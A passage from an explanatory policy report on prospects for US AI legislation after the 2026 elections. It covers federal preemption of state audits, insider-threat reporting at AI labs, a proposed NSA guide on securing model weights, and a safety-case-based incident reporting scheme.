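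A new federal law may take a while. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what shape AI legislation would take and thought that states might move faster. With the other party holding the White House, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A new law could also weaken oversight. If Congress overrode state laws with weaker rules, Illinois's audits might be canceled before the first one took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want any federal standard to be a minimum that states can exceed.

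Smaller measures might come first. A provision for the annual defense bill would require AI companies with government contracts to report possible insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. Senator Banks has described the problem partly in terms of Chinese nationals, and a reporting duty framed that way would invite biased reports unless it covered everyone's conduct equally. According to PYMNTS, another bill would have the National Security Agency write an AI security guide that covers model weights and insider threats. The guide would not be binding, but nuclear licensees already work largely from an industry manual that the NRC endorsed. AI developers could write a similar manual before any regulator exists, which would give auditors a standard to check them against.

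Ortega's proposal for reporting AI incidents would fit into that manual. He defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's written safety case, and would give the company 24 hours to tell the government. For vetting, the claim might be that only 60 named people can move the weights, and that no one can do it alone. If an engineer found a forgotten account that could copy the weights, the company would have to report it, even if nobody had used it. Such reports would reveal weaknesses before a theft, but companies might respond by making vaguer claims, so the manual should set the exact wording of the claims, including the number of people.
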